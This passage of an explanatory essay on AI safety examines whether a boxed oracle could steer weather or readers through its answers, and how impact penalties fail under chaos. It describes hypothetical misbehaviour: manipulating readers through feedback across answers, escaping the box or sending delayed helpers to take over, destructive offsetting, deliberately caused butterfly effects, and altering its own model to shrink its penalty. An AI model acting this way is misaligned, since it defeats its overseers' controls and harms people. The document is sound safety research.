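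Later work moved towards more realistic weather. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) uses control simulation experiments on Lorenz-96, a larger simplified model, to look for ways to prevent extremes. The 2025 cyclone study describes itself as the first to apply Sawada's approach to a simulated tropical cyclone, the type of storm that includes hurricanes. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) takes up synchronisation, another method from chaos research, which usually involves feeding one system a continuing signal from another until the first follows the second.

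A few studies look for a good disturbance to apply at the beginning, which is closer to what an oracle does. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an optimisation problem. But its controller changes the air directly and can choose where, whereas an oracle can only change the air around its reader.

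The disturbances in such studies aren't always small. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), a simulation of real weather sometimes became physically inconsistent and failed when the researchers allowed interventions as large as those in their simpler tests. The 2026 work on rainfall uses a machine-learning forecast model to design interventions, which is much faster than using a physics-based one. The machine-learning models tested so far don't reproduce the rain-driven growth of very small differences, so a nudge that works in one of them may not work in the real atmosphere.

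So far, all of this research has been done in computer simulations. It gives good reason to think that chaotic systems respond to small nudges from a controller that keeps monitoring them, but very little evidence that anyone could produce a particular storm in September by choosing a single nudge in April.

### What a long series of answers would allow

Most oracles would answer more than one question, so they wouldn't need to see as far ahead. Suppose some system is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state each day. Left alone, it has about a one in a billion chance of staying good for 30 days in a row. Suppose also that an oracle gives one answer a day, chosen from ten, and each answer would lead to an independent random draw of the next day's state. If the oracle can see just one day ahead, it fails on a given day only if all ten draws are bad, a 1 in 1,024 chance. It keeps the system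 good for all 30 days about 97 per cent of the time.

To steer like this, the oracle needs new measurements. The controller in the doubling map works because it measures the number at every step. A boxed oracle receives no information except its questions. If they are all about Turing machines, it learns nothing about the state of the system it is trying to steer, so a thousand answers improve its aim no more than one would. If someone asks every morning whether it will rain and attaches the latest satellite data, the oracle has the measurements that feedback requires.

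The oracle's nudges must also be strong enough, and arrive soon enough, to correct the errors that have built up since the last measurement. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. A change in how a reader turns their head can't correct an error of a metre per second in the wind across a continent, and its effect would arrive weeks too late anyway. To use such weak nudges, the oracle would need measurements about as fine as the nudges, and would need them every few seconds if small eddies become unpredictable as fast as the shell model suggests. So even thousands of answers wouldn't let it steer a hurricane by disturbing the air in the room.

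People are easier to steer than the atmosphere because a reader's next question often shows how they took the last answer, and an oracle with access to the earlier conversation can adjust what it says. It only has to detect when the reader is drifting away from the target outcome and choose the next answer accordingly. It doesn't have to predict the reader's next year or control every neuron, which AI Impacts says would take precise microscopic signals inside the brain more than once a second. If the reader runs a cloud-seeding programme, the oracle could even influence the weather this way, through the programme's aircraft.

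Operators can interrupt this feedback by erasing the oracle's memory after each answer and giving it no information beyond the question. Christiano proposed going further and sterilising the box before anyone reads the answer. The oracle could still choose its answer badly, but it would never learn what happened next or get a second chance to influence events.

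## What happens when an AI is penalised for its effects in a chaotic world?

Instructing an oracle to keep its effects small can cause trouble even if the oracle never tries to steer anything. Armstrong was trying to write such an instruction, and Yudkowsky objected that in a chaotic world it would lead the AI to make enormous interventions. Much of their disagreement depends on how the designers calculate the AI's effects.

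### Two ways to subtract

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ is a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no amount of success can make up for a huge effect. R compares the world with a baseline, which in their version is a world where the AI never started. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects often uses a null action instead, which for an oracle might be a blank output.

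Armstrong distinguished two ways to make this comparison, by subtracting separate forecasts or by estimating the difference directly. For a single outcome W, such as a hurricane destroying Florida, the penalties are

R (forecasts) = |P(W after "YES") − P(W after a blank)|

R (direct) = P(W happens after one but not after the other)

Comparing forecasts measures the shift in odds, and comparing the two actual worlds directly measures the sensitivity. With the invented figures used earlier, the first gives zero and the second gives just under 4 per cent. If we add 999 more independent questions of the same kind, about storms in other places, the forecasts still agree on every one. But the chance that the two actual worlds agree on all 1,000 is less than one in a hundred quadrillion, so a penalty for any difference at all is practically at its maximum, and it would be just as high if the oracle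 had said "NO".

This is why Armstrong preferred to compare forecasts. He and Levinstein add that an AI's limitations help to separate its accidental effects from its deliberate ones, because if the AI can't predict a chaotic event, it will give that event similar probabilities whatever it does.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. Daniel Filan, who collected test cases for impact penalties as a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, was less sure. He worried that an AI free to settle many close calls could have far too much influence over how the world develops.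 A penalty based on comparing forecasts is a reasonable answer to both concerns, because it is zero if the AI has no idea how the voter will react to the breakfast and large if the AI knows.

Choosing what to forecast is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest coarse-graining the world by billions of measurements, so that worlds matching on every measurement form one cell. R is then the largest difference between the two forecasts in the probability of any one cell. But there are so many cells that each has a minuscule probability in both forecasts. Suppose there are 1,000 independent yes/no measurements with even odds, and the AI raises the chance of "yes" to 60 per cent on all of them. The most likely cell then has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²²², so R is practically zero even though the AI has changed the odds of every measurement.

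Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum might work. One is the total variation distance, which is more than 0.99 out of 1 in this example. But it also grows if the measurements become fine enough to record where the air molecules are. A simpler remedy is to add up the shifts in each separate measurement, although this misses changes that appear only when two measurements are taken together.

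### An AI that repairs its own effects

In Yudkowsky's scene, the oracle destroys Florida to make up for a hurricane that its answer prevented. A penalty based on the difference between the actual worlds with and without the answer would encourage this, since Florida is in ruins in the world without it. He also predicted that coarse-graining wouldn't help, and that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to push the world back onto its old course.

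Comparing forecasts removes the oracle's motive to destroy Florida in the hurricane case, unless it can foresee the hurricane. When it chooses its answer, it gives a hurricane a 2 per cent chance with or without the "YES", so there is no difference to offset. If it recalculates at the end of the season, it knows that Florida is safe but still can't tell what would have happened after a blank screen, so its forecast for that world remains 2 per cent. The gap is then 2 percentage points, and destroying Florida would widen it to 98.

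Christiano replied instead that a bounded goal limits how far the AI will go. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty. Doing nothing then scores at least 0. A plan whose penalty, μR, is greater than 1 scores less than 0 however well it does the task, so the AI will never choose it. Designers therefore need a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 but leaves some useful plan with a positive score. Christiano didn't think this was so hard, given a coarse-graining on which the AI should have very little effect.

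His reply works only if the AI gets a small penalty for doing nothing. As Yudkowsky pointed out, an AI's circuits give off radiation whatever the screen shows. If the baseline is a world where the AI never ran, a direct comparison gives a silent AI the same huge penalty as a busy one. The AI can't avoid the penalty by staying silent, so it may as well work to reduce it. If the designers declare that silence counts as no impact, Yudkowsky expected the AI to always stay silent and use whatever the definition overlooked, such as the radiation, for its other goals. Comparing forecasts avoids the huge penalty for silence, because a computer's heat doesn't noticeably shift the odds of anything on the list of measurements, but a definition can still overlook something that matters.

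The cap also allows modest repairs. In Yudkowsky's example, the oracle's answer leads a researcher's relationship to break up. Suppose the answer earns u = 1 and raises the chance of a separation by 50 percentage points, and μ is 1. The answer alone scores 0.5. If the oracle could also keep the couple together through actions with a penalty of 0.2, it would score 0.8, so it would interfere, though not on an enormous scale. Comparing forecasts doesn't prevent this, because the oracle foresees the separation.

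Later researchers call this behaviour offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot is penalised for departing from a baseline, which is what would have happened if it had done nothing. In that baseline the vase breaks, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. One remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on, instead of from the start. The robot then has no reason to put the vase back, but it also has no reason to make repairs that people would want. If it opens the front door to go shopping and this will let the wind knock over a vase inside, it is penalised when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Lindner and colleagues conclude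 that nobody has found a baseline that prevents bad offsetting and allows good offsetting.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either, for example when the AI is driving on a motorway. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested replacing the null action with a policy already known to be safe. For an oracle, a blank screen is usually safe enough, although in the theorem example a refusal to answer would itself have revealed something.

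### A penalty that is always at its maximum

Direct comparison can also make a penalty useless. Yudkowsky later described an AI that realises any action will rearrange the whole atmosphere. Since it can't avoid changing the weather completely, the penalty gives it no reason not to send a hurricane wherever one would be useful.

Filan turned this into a test case in which an AI has to cool a data centre. Ordinary cooling disturbs the air, which changes where hurricanes strike but leaves their total number about the same. The AI could instead direct the same number of hurricanes at industrial countries, to stop those countries from emitting the greenhouse gases that make the data centre harder to cool. A good penalty should lead the AI to choose ordinary cooling.

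Suppose ordinary cooling earns u = 0.9 and the hurricanes earn u = 1. By direct comparison, both have R = 1, because both lead to weather unrelated to what would have followed from doing nothing. By comparing forecasts, ordinary cooling might have R = 0.01. The hurricanes have R = 0.98, because they raise the chance that a particular city is struck from 2 per cent to near certainty. The AI's scores are then:

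| Action | Direct, μ = 0.5 | Direct, μ = 2 | Forecasts, μ = 0.5 | Forecasts, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool in the ordinary way | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.895 | 0.88 |
| Direct the hurricanes | 0.5 | −1 | 0.51 | −0.96 |

If the penalty is based on direct comparison, the AI directs the hurricanes when μ is below 1 and does nothing when μ is above 1. No value of μ makes it cool the data centre in the ordinary way. If the penalty is based on comparing forecasts, the AI cools the data centre in the ordinary way for every μ between about 0.1 and 90.

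That range matters because nobody knows the right value of μ in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it gradually until the AI does something useful. They warn that a million steps might change nothing and the next might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. With direct comparison, the data centre example has no safe range.

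Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about chaotic environments in general. The formula they examine penalises the agent for the distance between the state it reaches and the state it would have reached by doing nothing. In a chaotic world that distance is large for every action, even moving about, so either the agent does nothing or the designers weaken the penalty until it no longer prevents real harm. This would matter less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, had such large effects, because the agent could do most jobs without them.

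They doubt that coarse-graining solves the problem, since a changed weather pattern shows up in coarse measurements too. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions. Making the agent a worse forecaster isn't an attractive remedy, because the agent needs good forecasts to avoid doing harm.

Their point about coarse measurements is correct for distances between states but doesn't apply to forecasts. A hurricane over Florida is a coarse event, but its probability still doesn't change. Their point about prediction applies to both distances and forecasts. An AI that foresaw everything would give each outcome a probability of 0 or 1, so comparing its forecasts would be the same as comparing the actual worlds. An AI probably couldn't predict storms that well months ahead, but it could come much closer when predicting people.

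### Counting only the next hour

Christiano's one-hour proposal reduces the problem by ending the comparison early. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he describes a quantum-controlled switch that determines whether the AI's actions have any effect. The penalty compares the world outside the box in the two cases over one hour. After 30 minutes, the operators shred everything in the box except a small register that holds the answer. After an hour, they take out the register and read it.

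Everything the reader does, including sneezing, then happens too late to count towards the penalty. The oracle therefore has no reason to prevent the sneeze, make up for a hurricane that no longer happens or suppress a useful theorem. Even heat leaking from the box has too little time to affect distant weather.

The benefit of the penalty is that it discourages escape. An AI told to maximise the chance that its operators press a reward button might break out and kill everyone to make sure the button gets pressed. Breaking out would have large effects within the hour, so with the penalty the AI does better by writing something in the register.

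Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's proposal amounted to an AI that cares only about the next hour, may output only a few bits, and is blown up afterwards. If so, he said, none of the safety came from measuring impact. Christiano replied that his proposal was "just a formalization of 'stay in the box'". He had already said that good hardware could achieve similar gains in such simple cases.

He also acknowledged that the AI could choose a malicious answer, since the penalty ignores what the answer does. The AI could also send out helpers that wait an hour before taking over the world, although this would be hard to do without predictably affecting the outside world within the hour. He doubted that anyone could define "the next hour" or "the inside of the box" for an AI.

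Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the answer from the penalty more directly. When their AI is off, another device produces a random message. The penalty compares the world where the AI wrote "YES" with the world where the device wrote "YES" by chance. The reader sees the same word in both, so the penalty counts neither the sneeze nor the consequences of a theorem. They warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

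They also suggest exempting a result instead of the message. Suppose an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, where the device would have picked one at random. A year later, the owners announce whether that stock did best. The penalty is calculated only from worlds where they announce a success, which would have had a one in a thousand chance with the device. The AI is allowed to make success more likely, but the world that follows has to resemble one where the owners were lucky. This rules out advice that makes them rich by wrecking the economy, as long as a lucky random pick would hardly ever have that effect.

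### Does ignorance of the victims excuse the harm?

If only foreseeable effects count, an AI might seem free to do harm as long as it can't tell who will suffer. Yudkowsky asked whether it would then be all right to release poison into the environment without knowing whom it would hurt.

Suppose a factory releases a chemical that kills one in every 1,000 people in a town of 100,000. Nobody can predict which residents will die, and each resident's risk of death rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A penalty equal to the largest increase in any one resident's risk would therefore be tiny. But the AI can predict about 100 deaths from the chemical. If about 900 residents die in an ordinary year, with the usual random variation, the chance of more than 950 deaths rises from about 5 per cent to about 94 per cent. A penalty based on the town's total deaths would therefore be very large.

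A sneeze also changes who dies, but it leaves the expected number of hurricane deaths the same, whereas the poison raises the number of deaths. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies to a rule that ignores any harm whose victims are unknown, but not to a comparison of forecasts that includes total deaths.

The penalty should compare whole distributions of outcomes, not just averages. Suppose an untested chemical is equally likely to cause 100 deaths in the town or to prevent 100. The expected number of deaths stays at 900, but the chance of between 850 and 950 deaths falls from about 90 per cent to about 5 per cent. Most people would want an AI to count a gamble like this as a large effect, but a penalty based only on averages would count it as no effect.

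### Butterfly effects on purpose

Alexander Turner, who helped to develop a penalty called attainable utility preservation, asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about such measures. His own penalty doesn't compare states of the world. It asks how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals:

R = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(null)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(null)| + …

Each Q measures how well the AI could expect to do at one of those goals afterwards. In practice, designers also divide the total by a scaling factor.

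Filan replied that switching on any computer that does something important changes the world's path. Its heat alters the weather, and people who wait for it to finish do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. He suspected that a measure of an AI's effects could ignore such changes only if it used a description of the world close to the one people use when they judge what is valuable. Teaching an AI that description might take as much human guidance as teaching it human values, and then the penalty would be unnecessary. He called this an impression, not yet a belief.

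Victoria Krakovna, who had developed a related penalty, agreed that butterfly effects were a major problem. She didn't think describing the world in human terms would solve it, since people distinguish a world where one child exists from a world where another does. People avoid the problem because they can't foresee that taking a different route to work will lead to a different child being born, and they hold themselves responsible only for what is easy to predict.

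She saw two ways to give an AI a similar excuse. Designers could find a way to separate butterfly effects from other effects and treat them as part of the baseline, or they could measure impact with a weak model of the world that doesn't capture them. But unlike people, an AI might be able to cause butterfly effects on purpose. If those effects carried no penalty, it could use them to achieve any goal it had. Filan agreed, and said his hurricane test illustrated the point.

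The danger is clearest if the AI plans with a strong model and calculates its penalty with a weak one. It could then deliberately cause a storm that the weak model can't predict, and receive no penalty for it. Using the strong model for both prevents this, because the AI can't deliberately cause a storm without expecting it. But an AI that could predict storms well enough to cause them deliberately would also predict the ones it would cause by accident, so its penalty would be large whatever it did.

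One solution is to penalise only the changes that could be predicted at a fixed date before the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what changes one could predict knowing only that the AI will be switched on, and Christiano likewise fixed the AI's beliefs at the moment of deciding what kind of AI to release. Suppose an oracle will later be able to foresee every storm perfectly. If it will ignore the weather when it answers, today's estimate of the chance of a hurricane is 2 per cent with or without it. If it will choose between two answers to get a hurricane, the estimate is nearly 4 per cent, and with 32 possible answers it is about 48 per cent. The penalty therefore applies only to storms the oracle causes deliberately, however good its foresight becomes.

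This requires whoever makes the early forecast to know what the oracle wants, which designers are usually unsure about. An early forecast also averages over everything that might happen, so it barely changes if the oracle would do something terrible only in a one-in-a-million situation. Filan was most hopeful about looking inside an AI to see whether it is deliberately optimising some part of the world it should leave alone. That would cover such rare cases, but he thought it might require several philosophical advances, including a better understanding of what optimisation is.

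Krakovna was less worried that chaos makes every action irreversible. No action can restore the exact earlier state of the air, but an AI can preserve its options. If one of the goals in Turner's formula is to have vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve whatever the weather does. So the penalty can apply to a broken vase without applying to storms, if somebody chooses sensible goals. She expected randomly chosen goals to depend mostly on things like the positions of air molecules, and a penalty based on such goals would not register the broken vase.

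### Better forecasts and newer penalties

A penalty based on forecasts depends on who is forecasting. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner accepts this and calls impact "subjectively objective", like probability. What counts as a large effect depends on what the observer knows, but given that knowledge, it isn't a matter of taste.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also conclude that only predictable impact should count. They point out that this excludes the storms but still counts many predictable effects that don't matter. In an example they take from Armstrong, an AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, and that this will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. By mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. They therefore agree with Filan that a measure of impact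 has to reflect what people care about.

But they think impact would be easier to teach than values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event. An AI can also be cautious and treat an act as impactful if anybody would call it that. This addresses part of Filan's worry that the penalty would become unnecessary, although nobody has shown how much human guidance it would save.

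Naiff and Goel are more worried about the model that makes the forecasts. As an AI learns more, it will foresee effects it used to miss, and its measure of impact may come to differ from what people mean by "impact". The AI also has a reason to alter its own model, because its penalty is smaller if it believes its effects are small. In the poison example, it could avoid learning whether the chemical is toxic. Naiff and Goel found very little research on either problem. Armstrong and Levinstein had also noticed the second problem, and warned designers not to define the AI's probabilities as the output of a particular machine, because the AI could physically alter that machine.

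Experiments offer little guidance so far, because a penalty that works on a small grid hasn't been tested against chaos on the scale of the weather. Krakovna thought the most informative step would be to try impact measures outside grid worlds, which are simple simulations made of squares. Turner and colleagues later tested his penalty in somewhat more complex environments. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes such measures as limited to relatively simple settings, because they require an AI to observe the state of its environment.

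*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts Turner's penalty to an AI that can't observe everything. The penalty compares expected values under the AI's beliefs before and after an action, for features such as whether the off switch still works. Storms the AI can't foresee therefore cancel out, as in Armstrong's formula. Nayebi also weights the objectives so that avoiding impact outranks doing the task, which prevents the AI from accepting a large effect in exchange for more success at the task.

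Two of the earlier difficulties remain. Expected values can miss a gamble that is equally likely to help or harm, unless one of the chosen features reveals it. In Nayebi's single-round version, the null action also leaves the world unchanged, whereas real weather changes even if the AI does nothing. A version for longer tasks would need a baseline that changes too, or it would penalise the AI for events it didn't cause, such as the arrival of hurricane season.

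Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight μ automatically, raising it after each harmful result and lowering it after safe ones. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, but it relies on seeing the harm soon after the action, and a storm the action helped cause may come months later.

Even with a perfect formula, someone would still have to get an AI to follow it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) points out that writing down a motive doesn't tell anyone how to train it into an AI, and calls this training problem the top technical challenge in the field.
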